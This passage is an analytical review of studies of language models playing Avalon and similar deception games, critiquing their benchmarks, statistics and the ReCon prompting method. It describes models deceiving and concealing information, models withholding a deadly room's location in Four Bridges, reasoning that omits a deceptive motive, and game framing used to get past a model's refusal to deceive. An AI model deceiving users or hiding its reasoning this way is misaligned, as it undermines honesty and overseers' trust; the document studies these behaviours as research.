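In a second task, Stepputtis and colleagues told the models who the two evil players were and asked them to identify Merlin. They give 0.17 as the random baseline, but it should be 0.25, because an Assassin in a six-player game chooses among four good players. GPT-4's final guess was right in at most two of the six games, and in none when it had both chat and state. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 1.00 on a looser measure, whether it named Merlin at any point in the game, but its final guess was right in only one game in six. Even random guessing,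 with a new guess each round, scores 0.60 on the looser measure.

The human score of 0.50 for the final guess comes from the players themselves, mostly from the Assassins' actual choices. Stepputtis and colleagues chose three test games that good won, in which the Assassin must have missed Merlin, and two that evil won by naming Merlin, so the score partly reflects their selection. A better benchmark is the Assassins' record across all 20 games, in which they found Merlin in nine of 16 attempts (56%).

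### Following one player's reasoning

Two people can follow the same game and reasonably suspect different players. In *InMind*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn how one person reasons and apply that to new games. They recruited 73 experienced players and chose one at random as their subject. The subject watched five six-player games from another player's point of view and played in 25 more, with different players each time. The players spoke Mandarin over voice chat. The subject wrote a note after each round on whom they suspected and what they planned to do, and a short review after each game, for a total of 160 notes and 30 reviews.

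Li and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and open models with as few as 7 billion parameters. Each model wrote a profile of the subject from the five watched games, then used that profile in four tasks on the other 25.

The first task was to identify the subject among six anonymous players. DeepSeek-R1 did best, picking correctly in six of 25 games (24.0%). Random guessing would average about four, and would get six or more nearly a quarter of the time. GPT-4o scored 16.0%, the same as a simple program that matched the wording of the subject's notes to what each player had said. These results show little sign that the profiles helped.

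Li and colleagues then blanked out the player numbers in the subject's reviews and asked the models to fill them in. The models did well when they could also read the subject's notes from each round, but much worse without them. Three human experts did well either way. The subject might complain in a review that a player never voiced any doubt but not say when, so the reader has to work out which part of the game the comment refers to, and the notes provide much of the information needed to do that.

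The third task is the most direct test of whether a model can follow someone's reasoning over time. The models received the game one round at a time and filled in player numbers that had been removed from the subject's notes, with 791 blanks or groups of blanks to fill. DeepSeek-R1 got 50.3% right and GPT-4o 44.0%. Adding the subject's note from the previous round, which should help a model that can track how a suspicion develops, changed accuracy by between −3.5 and +1.7 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that the models treat each round as a separate case.

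This may be right, but two other things could have lowered the scores. The models had to summarize earlier rounds themselves and could have lost facts in doing so, as GPT-3.5 did in AvalonBench. Some blanks also have no answer in the public record. If the subject writes that they will accuse Player 4 next to see how he reacts, even someone who understood their style well might have expected Player 2.

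The last task was to identify roles from the subject's point of view, over 93 rounds. Giving the models the subject's notes improved their average accuracy with every prompt that Li and colleagues compared. But the subject often wrote down whom they suspected, so a model could improve by copying those guesses without getting any better at inferring roles from the talk.

### Roles, false statements and aims

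A player's role does not determine whether a given remark is true, and neither tells an observer why the player made it. Suppose A and B go on a quest together and one fail card turns up. In this game A is evil, B is good, and the others then comment:

| Speaker | Remark | Is it true? | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servant | "B must have played fail." | No | To help good, by an honest mistake |
| Merlin | "I have no idea which of them it was." | No | To hide what he knows from the Assassin |
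| Minion | "At least one of those two is evil." | Yes | To keep attention away from himself |
| Assassin | "I'm good, so send me next time." | No | To get onto a quest |

An observer who treats everyone who makes a false remark as evil would accuse the Servant and Merlin and clear the Minion. Identifying roles, spotting false statements and explaining players' aims are therefore separate tasks, and a good score on one is only weak evidence of skill at the others.

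In *Looking Into The Past*, Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify each of the 2,384 messages from Stepputtis's games as true or deceptive, first with the message alone and then with all the earlier messages from that game. Including the earlier messages raised accuracy from 37.8% to 69.5%.

This improvement is smaller than it looks because 82% of the messages are labeled "true", so answering "true" every time scores 82%. Several older text classifiers that Clay and colleagues tested did that. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true messages and the accuracy on deceptive ones, corrects for this imbalance. It rose only from 0.520 to 0.525, and a constant answer scores 0.5.

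The two accuracy figures imply that, without the earlier dialogue, Gemini called about 74% of the deceptive messages deceptive, but also about 70% of the true ones. With the dialogue, these rates fell to about 26% and 21%. The dialogue made Gemini much less likely to call messages deceptive, but almost no better at telling the two kinds apart. On a balanced sample of 480 messages, scores ranged from 50.6% to 54.8% across five prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash is a cheap, older model, so newer ones may do better.

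The labels are also a problem. Clay and colleagues chose Avalon partly because good players also have reasons to lie, but Stepputtis and colleagues labelled deception only in evil players' messages. A message in which Merlin pretends to know nothing therefore counts as true. Clay and colleagues also trained the older classifiers on games of Mafia in which they marked everything a mafia member said as deceptive, so those labels reflect the speaker's role rather than whether each statement was deceptive. They say they struggled to label the Avalon messages accurately themselves.

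### Linking what players say to why

In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to cover aims as well. Their dataset has 250 five-player games without Merlin, the Assassin or any other special role, so only the two evil players have anything to hide. One good player, the Investigator, speaks last in each round and has to identify them.

The games are almost entirely synthetic. Saad and colleagues fixed the roles and quest results in advance and used rules to choose teams and votes. Every proposed team was approved, so an observer cannot learn from rejected proposals. For each round, the researchers assigned a tactic to each of four of the five players, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a version of the discussion using those tactics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then picked the better version and corrected it where needed. This produced 5,000 utterances over 1,000 rounds, 4,000 of them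 labelled with one of 37 tactics.

The tactics differ in truthfulness and in the speaker's intent. "Truthful misdirection", for instance, means giving accurate details that draw attention away from what matters, while a good player can make an "honest mistake". Only 122 of the 1,610 uses of evil-only tactics are in the category for saying things the speaker knows to be false. A method that detects only lies would find little in most of the rest. These proportions result from how Saad and colleagues built the games, so they do not measure how often people lie.

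For each round, the dataset also includes written reasoning from the Investigator's point of view. For each player, this includes an explanation of their behaviour assuming they are good, another assuming they are evil, a suspicion rating, and an estimate of what they believe. For the strongest suspects, it also covers what they want the Investigator to believe, which requires second-order perspective-taking. GPT-5.4 wrote two versions without seeing the roles, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose between them.

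By the end of the game, the reasoning Claude chose identifies exactly the right evil pair in 233 of 250 games (93.2%). Quest results alone would identify the pair in only 12 games, and a random guess among the pairs consistent with those results would be right about 32% of the time. Saad and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence comes from the dialogue. Claude saw the true roles and used them to break ties, which could inflate the 93.2% figure. This probably had little effect, since two people who did not know the roles made the same choice as Claude in 96 and 97 of 100 cases.

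The dialogue may reveal roles more readily than human talk does. About 86% of the labelled utterances use a tactic that only one side was allowed, so an observer who recognised the tactics would know most speakers' sides without considering the quests.

Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 games and tested it on the other 25. They first had it imitate the chosen reasoning and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. Each model had to name the evil pair at the end of the game, working from its own earlier reasoning:

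| Reader | Games with exactly the right pair, of 25 | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained version of Qwen3-8B | 18 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 0.62 |
| Naming all four candidates | 0 | 0.67 |
| Naming two at random | About 4 | 0.50 |

The count of exact pairs is a better measure here than F1, which would rank DeepSeek-V4-Pro below a reader that accuses everyone, although DeepSeek solved 12 games and that reader would solve none. A reader using only quest results would solve about eight games in 25, so the stronger models must have learned something from votes or talk, but DeepSeek's lead over that baseline could be luck. A two-game gap between models means little. Claude Opus 5.5's score comes from a reworded prompt because it initially refused to continue in 16 of the games, which Anthropic's system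 flagged as attempts to extract its reasoning.

Results on the test also depend heavily on the beliefs a model carries forward. The untrained Qwen3-8B solved 72% of the games when its prompt included the dataset's reasoning from earlier rounds, but only 24% or 48%, depending on the prompt, when it relied on its own. The dataset's reasoning often already contained the answer, and copying its previous verdict would have solved 18 of the 25 games.

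Saad and colleagues tested the trained models on Stepputtis's 20 human games, this time from a Servant's seat. The version that did best on the synthetic games found the exact pair in seven games. The untrained model found it in four with the same prompt, and in eight with the prompt for a version that does not label tactics. Over all rounds, training raised F1 from 0.43–0.46 to 0.53–0.60, mainly because the trained models named more players. Accusing all five candidates every time would score 0.57, so the higher F1 is weak evidence that the models learned to read human players. Changing the prompt affected exact answers more than training did. When Saad and colleagues added advice on weighing evidence, a fuller game record and a reminder of how many players to name, the untrained model found the exact pair in eight games instead of one.

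## Role concealment by evil players and by Merlin

The models in those tests only had to infer other players' roles. A model playing an evil role or Merlin also has to hide its own role, and evil players and Merlin need different kinds of concealment.

An evil player hides his allegiance. His simplest plan is to say what a Servant would say in his place. He can do this for most of the game and has to depart from it only when he plays a fail card or helps a teammate onto a quest. Knowing who is evil often puts him at risk, because a Servant wouldn't know.

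Merlin has to use his knowledge without revealing that he has it. If he talks and votes exactly like a Servant, the Assassin can't identify him from his behavior, but his side gains nothing from his knowledge.

A hint from Merlin can reduce good's chance of winning, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the first good player to speak in a five-player game accuses exactly the right two people. Merlin would do this with probability 0.30, and a Servant would do it by luck or bluff with probability 0.05. The Assassin's belief that the speaker is Merlin rises from 1/3 to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.05), or 0.75. Suppose also that the accusation raises good's chance of completing three quests from 50% to 80%. Good then wins 0.8 × 0.25, or 20% of games, compared with 0.5 × 2/3, or 33%, without the accusation. If Servants made such accusations with probability 0.20, however, the Assassin's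 belief would rise only to 0.43 and good would win about 46% of games, so Merlin can hint more safely when Servants also make bold accusations.

### Silence, false statements, votes and early passing

Players can conceal information without lying. The table gives an example of each method and a reason for the same behaviour unrelated to deception. *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) prints the false statement as a sample remark, and the early passing comes from one of Ellawela's games. The other two examples are invented.

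| Method | Example | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | A Minion says nothing when the leader picks the Assassin for a quest | He has nothing to add |
| False statement | Morgana begins a proposal with "As a loyal servant" | None, since she knows her own role |
| Misleading vote | Merlin approves a team with an evil member so that his votes look like a Servant's | He fears a fifth rejection, which can lose the game |
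| Early passing | Eve, an evil player, plays success on the first and third quests, then sabotages a later one | She expected a teammate to play fail |

Clay and colleagues describe deception as intentionally leading someone to believe something that the deceiver does not believe. By this definition, whether most of these cases count as deception depends on the player's motive. Eve deceived the others if she passed the quests so that they would think she was good, but not if she was leaving the sabotage to her teammate. The others saw the same two successful quests either way and may have trusted her just as much.

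Evil players have good reasons to pass a quest other than building trust. The first quest in a five-player game takes two people. If one is evil and plays fail, the other knows who did it. If both are evil, two fail cards expose them both, so each may prefer to let the other play fail. They can't agree in private on who should do it, and if each tosses a coin, the quest succeeds a quarter of the time without either having planned it. An experimenter could rule out such accidents by counting only quests with one evil player on the team. The count would still include players who passed to avoid exposure, which is closer to hiding evidence than to building trust.

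Other definitions give very different counts. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) defines deception broadly, as leaving others with a false or incomplete picture. In its game, four models choose among four rooms. Three rooms hold food, which is worth most to a player who is alone in the room, and the fourth is a "death room" that loses the player a point. One model knows which room is the death room. Casey and colleagues classified that model's behaviour as deceptive in 73% of 392 runs, but put only one run in the category for false statements about a room or the model's own knowledge. Far more often, the model suggested the death room to someone else or kept quiet while others planned to enter it.

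Casey and colleagues report each category separately, so readers who prefer a narrower definition of deception can redo the count. Their broad definition would be little use in Avalon, because anyone who keeps a role secret would be deceiving as soon as roles are dealt. A definition limited to false statements would miss votes, quest cards and true remarks chosen to mislead.

A single score for all the methods also hides differences in how well they work. In the video game *Among Us*, secret impostors sabotage a spaceship and kill its crew. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separately measures concealment, falsification and equivocation (vague or evasive talk) by language models playing the game. Players who lied or stayed silent tended to do worse, while equivocation made little difference.

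### Early evidence from GPT-3.5

At EMNLP 2024, a conference on language processing, Lan and colleagues presented one of the first catalogues of how language models behave in Avalon. Their players ran on GPT-3.5, with separate prompts for summarizing the game, analysing other players, planning, acting and speaking, and revised their strategies after each game. In six-player games against a system adapted from the game Werewolf, they won nine of ten games as good and all ten as evil.

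Lan and colleagues had ChatGPT help sort what players said about their identity in the first round. Players could disclose their role, withhold it or claim a false one, which the paper calls camouflage. Morgana claimed a false identity 10% of the time and the Assassin 15%. These figures may cover all 20 games, since 15% of ten is not a whole number. That would mean two false claims by Morgana and three by the Assassin.

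Lan and colleagues print Morgana's initial strategy, which tells her to "always pretend to be a loyal servant". Her false claims therefore at least partly followed instructions, although the paper describes this deception as spontaneous and adopted without explicit instructions in the players' initial strategy. A rate of 10% is low for something she was told always to do, but she may also have been trying to follow the instruction some of the times she withheld her role.

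Good players were worse at keeping secrets. They often revealed their roles at the start, and in the first round both Merlin and Percival shared too much of what they knew. This was especially risky because the rules in the prompt let the Assassin guess at the end of any round, rather than only after three successful quests. Good still won nine of its ten games, so the opposing Assassin can't have made much use of these slips. In one sample remark, a player recommends someone for a quest after noting that this person had "strongly implied their role as Morgana".

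Merlin also gave the Assassin a clue through whom he challenged. He often confronted Morgana and the Assassin, while Servants, who had no private information, tended to avoid confrontation. A good player who keeps challenging evil players is therefore probably not a Servant. Lan and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that the models adapted to their roles.

Their evil players rarely passed quests early in the game. They played fail on 84.0% of the quests they joined, against 36.5% for the comparison system, and joined quests slightly more often. The software counted unclear answers as fail cards, which may have raised both figures. The comparison system passed most of its quests as evil but won only one game in ten, so passing quests does not by itself show skill, and it helps only if the player later uses the trust it earns.

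### Memory, reputation and early passing in GPT-5.1

Ellawela's 188 games test a much stronger model. GPT-5.1 played every seat, and the games fall into four sets:

| Set | Games | Players per game | Memory of earlier games | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | Yes | Low |
| B | 60 | 5 to 10 | Yes | Low |
| C | 60 | 5 to 10 | No | Low |
| D | 18 | 5 | Yes | Six games each at low, medium and high |

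Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model can think before it answers. GPT-5.1 averaged 7.5 seconds per decision at low effort, 37.5 at medium and 107 at high. The prompts also reminded evil players to "deceive and create confusion while appearing trustworthy" and told Merlin to guide the team subtly without revealing what he knew. Because the prompts included these instructions, the games cannot show whether GPT-5.1 would deceive unprompted.

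In the sets with memory, all roles were revealed at the end of each game. Each player then wrote a short assessment of their own play and a note on everyone else. In later games, the players saw their last three self-assessments and all their notes on the others.

Ellawela used set A to study reputation. He counted positive words such as "trustworthy" in the notes from the first 20 games. Alice (76) and Diana (63) had the most, and Bob (42) and Eve (29) had the fewest. In the remaining games, Alice and Diana together filled 150 places on approved quest teams, 45.6% more than the 103 filled by Bob and Eve. The gap was still 38% when he excluded leaders' picks of themselves.

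If this effect is real, it matters for concealment, because an evil player with a good reputation gets more chances to sabotage. But the same model played all five seats, so Alice was not inherently more honest than Eve. Her reputation may have come partly from the roles she was dealt. The notes call her "straightforward" 28 times after games in which she was good and once after games in which she was evil. They use the word for Bob 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. A player who was dealt good roles more often in the first 20 games would therefore receive more praise. Leaders may also have favoured some names or positions in the list of players. Fifty games without memory and with the same names would help separate these explanations, but set C has only ten five-player games.

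Memory might also make evil players easier to catch, if players really do behave differently depending on their role. The notes can't establish this, because players wrote them after learning everyone's role and could have fitted their descriptions to what they had learned. Win rates are slightly better evidence. Evil won 40 of the 60 games in set B, with memory, and 48 of the 60 in set C, without it. Even if the games were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the games in set B were not independent. Some players also grew wary of relying on reputation. In the 35th game of set A, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

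The effort settings produced the most striking result:

| Games | Reasoning effort | Games with early passing |
|---|---|---|
| Set D | Low | 0 of 6 |
| Set D | Medium | 5 of 6 |
| Set D | High | 4 of 6 |
| Other five-player games | Low | 27 of 76 |

Early passing occurred in nine of the 12 games at medium or high effort (75%), against 36% in the larger low-effort group. Sets A, B and C contain only 70 five-player games, so the 76 probably include the six from set D. With so few games at higher effort, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 91%, compared with about 26% to 47% at low effort. This is reasonable evidence that more thinking goes with more early passing, but it gives only a poor estimate of the size of the difference.

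The matched comparison within set D, nine of 12 against none of six, makes the effect look larger than it probably is. If low-effort players pass early in about 39% of games, as they did in the other 70 games, six games in a row without it would happen about one time in 20. Their true rate in set D is probably well above zero. The games in set D also share memories, so one player's successful trick could spread to later games, and the 18 games therefore provide less evidence than 18 independent games would.

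When evil players pass early quests, Ellawela interprets this as a plan to build trust before sabotaging. He counts the games in which it happened but does not separate the possible motives or report how often an evil player had the chance to pass an early quest. Evil players are prompted to explain each quest card they choose, so the saved games could be sorted by stated motive.

The figures for assassination accuracy are much less reliable. The Assassin found Merlin in 67% of attempts at low effort, 75% at medium and 100% at high, but there were only three or four attempts at each level. Two hits in three attempts and four in four could easily occur even if effort had no effect. The larger low-effort data suggest that the 67% was itself luck. Ellawela's results for set B imply about 25 assassination attempts and five hits, whereas random guesses among the good players in those games would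 have averaged six hits.

The Assassin's low hit rate could mean that GPT-5.1 hides well as Merlin or that it reads other players badly as the Assassin, because the same model played both roles. A fairer test would be to give the same transcripts to several different Assassins, including people.

### When a model knows more than its character

To sound like a Servant, Merlin has to work out what a Servant would believe, even though his own prompt lists the evil players. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests a related skill outside Avalon. Psychologists use "curse of knowledge" to mean the difficulty people have setting aside what they know when they reason about someone who knows less.

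In one of Zhang's scenes, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse. A character who doesn't speak Spanish overhears them, and a companion asks what they said. The model playing the character can read the Spanish, but a reply that mentions the mirror or the warehouse would use knowledge the character doesn't have.

A model might also say "warehouse" by guessing. Zhang therefore pairs each of 480 scenes with a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. His measure, net use, is the share of replies that mention their own scene's fact minus the share that mention the twin's. A model that guesses without using the hidden fact should score about zero, and one that always reveals the fact scores 100 percentage points.

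Averaged over four kinds of question, 11 open-weight models had net use scores of 66.7 points for speech in a language their character did not know and 72.2 for speech the character could not hear. In the language case, ten of the 11 correctly stated what the character could understand in at least 87% of scenes when asked directly. Their net use was still 68.4 points in the scenes they got right, so misunderstanding the scene explains little of the failure with unknown languages. It explains more of the failure with unheard speech, where two of the models often misread whether the character could hear.

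The best-known commercial models did much better. This table covers only scenes in which the companion asks what was said, which is the question that produces the most leaks:

| Model | Net use, unknown language | Net use, unheard speech |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 open-weight models | 82 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
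| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The commercial models used the information in about 99% of replies when the character was allowed to know it, so they weren't just refusing to answer. More reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose score for the unknown language fell from 26.0 to 3.0 at high effort, but made almost no difference to the language score of the open-weight models as a group.

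Good results could also depend on how the prompt presented the scene. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, went from 0 to 62 points for unheard speech when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene's data. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 after a combination of changes. A model playing Merlin might therefore conceal its role under one Avalon prompt but reveal it under another.

The hidden fact came out even when the companion asked only what to do next, with the open-weight models still scoring 50.1 points. Merlin is in a similar situation, because other players rarely ask him who is evil but constantly ask whom to send on missions. In a second set of scenes, characters also had to choose between two places to search, and a fact they could not have known shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points. Merlin can give himself away in the same way through the teams he proposes.

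The comparison is limited because Zhang's scenes are short, contain one hidden fact and have no opponent trying to expose the character. The characters also have no reason to keep a secret, whereas Merlin knows that he loses if he is found. When Zhang added a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand, net use fell by about 20 points, so an explicit instruction helps but does not solve the problem.

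His most effective remedy was to remove the hidden fact from the model's input and leave only what the character could observe, which brought net use to zero. This would work poorly for Merlin, who needs his knowledge. A designer could instead have one model call draft several remarks from a Servant's point of view and a second call, given the evil players' identities, choose among them. The drafts would contain no secrets, but a clever Assassin might still learn something from Merlin's choice.

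### From the game to the model's character

Avalon's rules permit deception, and the prompts often require it. A model that conceals its role well has therefore shown that it can make others believe something false or keep them from learning something true, but not that it would mislead a user who expects an honest answer. Poor concealment isn't evidence of honesty either. The evil players who gave themselves away in AvalonBench may have been unable to hide their role, or may have taken a badly worded prompt literally.

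The survey *AI Deception* (2023) uses social deduction games as evidence that AI systems can deceive. One example is *Hoodwinked*, a text game in which a secret killer tries to avoid being voted out. GPT-4, playing the killer, denied a murder that another player had witnessed, which is reasonable evidence of an ability to deceive.

But users can also get around a model's refusals by presenting a request as a game. Wang and colleagues, for instance, give a case in which GPT-4 declines to deceive when asked directly but does so as an Avalon player. If a fictional framing is enough to change the answer, anyone who wants deceptive text can supply one. On this view, behaviour in Avalon is some evidence of how a model will treat people, because it shows what the model will do for a user who calls the task a game, and people who later read the text may not know it was written for one.

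Permission to lie seems to matter, though models also act against their stated plans without it. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares models' declared next actions in a sustainability game with the actions they then took. Their actions contradicted 44% of their declarations when the rules did not permit lying and 65% when the rules permitted it. Some of these mismatches may be changes of plan rather than lies, but that would not obviously explain the increase.

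Casey and colleagues come closer to measuring a disposition to deceive, because no player in *Four Bridges* is assigned a deceptive role or told to deceive. The informed model can warn the others and still earn the top score. Under the same rules, GPT-5.6 Terra behaved deceptively in 6% of its runs, while Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every run, so the rules alone cannot explain the difference. Casey and colleagues expect similar behaviour wherever models face similar incentives, including outside games.

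Casey and colleagues also give reasons for caution. Every model is prompted to maximize its score, and the informed one is told that its knowledge is secret, so withholding it is a sensible way to play. A model may also care less about consequences that it takes to be fictional. When the prompt added that the death room was permanently fatal, only Claude Opus 5's deception rate changed much, falling from 100% to 76%. When all the players were told that one of them knew which room was the death room, deception collapsed in six of the eight models, falling from 90% to zero in GPT-5.6 Sol. Casey and colleagues suspect that the other players' questions pressured the informed model to reveal what it knew.

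Researchers could test whether concealment in Avalon carries over to users by giving the same model two matched tasks, one presented as a game and the other as ordinary work, with the same secret and the same reward for hiding it. If the model hid the secret only in the game, its play would be weak evidence about its honesty at work. The permission to deceive would no longer explain the model's behaviour if it hid the secret in both tasks.

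## Recursive contemplation

A Merlin who wants to give a useful hint has to judge how the Assassin will hear it. In October 2023, Wang and colleagues proposed Recursive Contemplation (ReCon), which prompts a language model to make this kind of judgment before it speaks. The model thinks in private, drafts a speech, imagines how the other roles would react, and then revises the speech. ReCon uses only prompts, with no extra training or game data.

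Wang and colleagues designed recursive contemplation around failures they had seen in players that used ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. In one case, the Assassin suggested replacing a good player with an evil one for balance, and a Servant agreed, reasoning that an evil player could help the quest succeed. In another, Merlin objected to a team by announcing that he was Merlin and knew it had an evil member. In a third, Morgana left the Assassin off a team to win the good players' trust, but her step-by-step reasoning did not mention this motive, which is a problem for anyone overseeing the models.

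### From private guess to public speech

A ReCon player goes through five steps before each speech:

1. G′ₖ ~ GuessRoles(H, Iₖ, Gₖ), after which G′ₖ replaces Gₖ
2. Tₖ ~ Think(H, Iₖ, G′ₖ, p)
3. Sₖ ~ Speak(Tₖ, G′ₖ, H, Iₖ, p)
4. Oₖ ~ ImagineListeners(Sₖ, Iₖ, H)
5. T′ₖ, S′ₖ ~ Refine(Tₖ, Sₖ, H, Oₖ, Iₖ, p)

The sign ~ means that the model generates the text on the left from a prompt containing the items in brackets.

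| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k | The player about to speak |
| H | The discussion so far, which everyone can read |
| Iₖ | The private information that comes with player k's role |
| Gₖ, G′ₖ | Player k's previous and updated guesses about the others' roles |
| Tₖ, T′ₖ | Player k's first and revised private thoughts |
| Sₖ, S′ₖ | Player k's draft and revised speech |
| Oₖ | Player k's analysis of how the other roles would hear the draft |
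| p | The instructions for the current task |

The agent adds only the revised speech, S′ₖ, to the public discussion. Wang and colleagues call steps 1 to 3 "formulation contemplation" and steps 4 and 5 "refinement contemplation". Steps 1 and 4 are their versions of first-order and second-order perspective-taking, respectively. A single prompt covers steps 2 and 3, so each speech appears to take four model calls.

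The player saves its guesses about the others' roles and returns to them before its next speech, but it does not save its analysis of what the others think of it. In step 4, the player is also told to consider how each role would hear the draft, not how each player would. Merlin therefore imagines a typical Assassin. If he suspects that Player 2 is the Assassin, he is not prompted to consider what Player 2 already believes about him.

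### One speech by Merlin

In a hypothetical six-player game, Player 4 is Merlin and knows that Players 2 and 5 are evil. Players 1 and 5 went on the first quest, which produced one fail card. Player 2 now proposes a team of Players 2, 3 and 6, and it is Player 4's turn to speak.

| Step | What Player 4 writes |
|---|---|
| Guess the roles | Players 2 and 5 are certainly evil. Player 3 may be Percival. |
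| Think | Player 2 must not go. So far the others have reason to suspect only Players 1 and 5. |
| Draft a speech | "Players 2 and 5 are working together. Send Players 1 and 3 with me instead." |
| Imagine the listeners | Servants would ask how I know. The Assassin would notice that nothing public points to Player 2, and that I trust Player 1 although he was on the failed quest. |
| Revise the thought | I need a reason for leaving out Player 2 that a Servant could also have. |
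| Revise the speech | "Someone on the first team played fail, so leave out Players 1 and 5 for now. I suggest Players 3, 4 and 6." |

The revised speech keeps both evil players off the quest and relies on evidence everyone has seen, but it still gives the Assassin a clue. Suppose a good player other than Merlin in this seat would choose two companions at random from Players 2, 3 and 6. She would leave out Player 2 one time in three, whereas Merlin would always do so. The Assassin's probability that Player 4 is Merlin should then rise from 1/4 to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3), or 0.50.

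After the fail card, a Servant in Player 4's seat would have seven possible evil pairs left, so a random guess would name Players 2 and 5 one time in seven. Hearing the draft, which names that pair, should therefore raise the Assassin's belief that Player 4 is Merlin to 0.70. The revision hides Merlin much better, though he still doesn't sound exactly like a Servant.

### How good the role guesses are

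In one printed example, a Servant using ReCon used quest results to judge other players. Players 1 and 2 had gone on a quest that failed, and Player 2 had then gone on one that succeeded. Player 1 claimed to be loyal and suggested that a teammate had caused the failure. The Servant replied that Players 2 and 6 had proven reliable on the successful quest and that the group should be careful with Player 1. Wang and colleagues count this as detecting Player 1's deception.

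The Servant was right to suspect Player 1 but trusted Player 2 too much. If the Servant was the third member of the successful team, and evil players play a fail card with probability 0.7, Bayes' rule gives a probability of being evil of 0.80 for Player 1, 0.32 for Player 2 and 0.12 for Player 6. Each started at 0.40, so the successful quest clears Player 2 far less than the Servant's remark implies.

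ReCon's prompt may encourage this kind of mistake. The model has only two labels for each role guess, "Certain" and "Unknown", so it can't record that Player 1 is probably evil and Player 2 possibly evil. Telling the model to guess roles also doesn't guarantee that it can infer them correctly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their players reason less well than human experts, citing the Percival who failed to work out from Morgana's proposal which player was Merlin.

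### Wins with ChatGPT and Claude

Wang and colleagues tested ReCon in six-player games with all four special roles. When ReCon players were good, the evil players used chain-of-thought prompting. When ReCon players were evil, the good players used ReCon too. ReCon beat chain-of-thought prompting on the good side with both ChatGPT and Claude 2, and on the evil side with ChatGPT.

The win rates that they state for the ChatGPT games are below. The evil rates in the second and third rows are the remainders.

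| Good players | Evil players | Good wins | Evil wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, GPT-3.5 | Chain of thought | 15.0% | 85.0% |
| Chain of thought, GPT-4 | Chain of thought | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| ReCon, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Chain of thought | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| ReCon | ReCon | 19.4% (as printed) | 70.6% |

Wang and colleagues do not give the number of games in their description of these matches, but the percentages fit small samples. Three wins in 20 games is 15.0%, eight in 20 is 40.0%, and 15 in 18 is 83.3%. Some games may have ended early because a model answered in the wrong format. For instance, players had to put each vote in square brackets. ChatGPT and Claude met such format requirements more than 90% of the time in full games, but Llama-2-70b-chat consistently failed to meet them, so Wang and colleagues could not test ReCon with it.

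If ReCon did win 15 of 18 games, its true win rate could plausibly be from about 61% to 94%. Even the bottom of that range is far above the baseline's 15.0%, so luck does not explain the improvement. The choice of model explains part of it. In the ReCon games, GPT-3.5 wrote the first thoughts and speeches and GPT-4 revised them, while the baseline players used only GPT-3.5. To check this, Wang and colleagues ran chain-of-thought players entirely on GPT-4, and those players won 40.0% of their games. The remaining 43-point gap is the fairer estimate of what the method adds. ReCon also did better in the Claude games, for which the paper lists only one version of the model.

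The opposition was weak, however. A good team of four that completed three quests in every game would win only 75% of its games against an Assassin who guessed at random. ReCon's 83.3% is higher, which could be luck or mean that the Assassin guessed worse than chance, as GPT-3.5 did in AvalonBench's games without discussion. Either way, the evil players hardly ever made three quests fail.

The last row of the table adds up to only 90%. Wang and colleagues do not explain this, but the most likely reason is a misprint, and 19.4% should be 29.4%. Evil's win rate of 70.6% matches 12 wins in 17 games, and winning the other five would give good 29.4%. Drawn or abandoned games are a less likely explanation, because no total below 100 games could produce both 19.4% and 70.6%.

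Wang and colleagues use this row to address the concern that ReCon might make models better at deceiving. Good wins a larger share of games when both sides switch from chain of thought to ReCon, and they conclude that the method helps models detect deception more than it helps them deceive. With the corrected figure, the comparison is between three wins in 20 games and five in 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

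The other rows are more concerning. Against good players using ReCon, evil's win rate rose from 16.7% to 70.6% when the evil players used it too. That 54-point gain is not far short of the 68 points the good side gained from ReCon. It also suggests that good's 83.3% win rate was due in large part to evil players giving themselves away. On this evidence, ReCon helps whichever side has it when the other side does not.

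### Other minds, or a second draft?

ReCon's players might win more because they consider what others think, or because they write more before speaking and keep most of it private. An ablation, which removes one part of a method and tests the rest, could help separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues removed each stage and each kind of perspective-taking in turn, and the win rate fell every time. Perspective-taking made the most noticeable difference for good players, while refinement mattered more for evil players.

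The contrast between the sides makes sense, since good players mostly need to identify roles and evil players mostly need to catch their own slips. But the good players also faced different opponents (chain-of-thought players) from the evil players, who faced ReCon. If each version played only about 20 games, as the percentages suggest, a single game shifts a win rate by five points or more.

Each ablation removes several things at once:

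| Part removed | What the player loses with it |
|---|---|
| Guessing the others' roles | A list of guesses carried from one speech to the next, and a reminder to use quest results |
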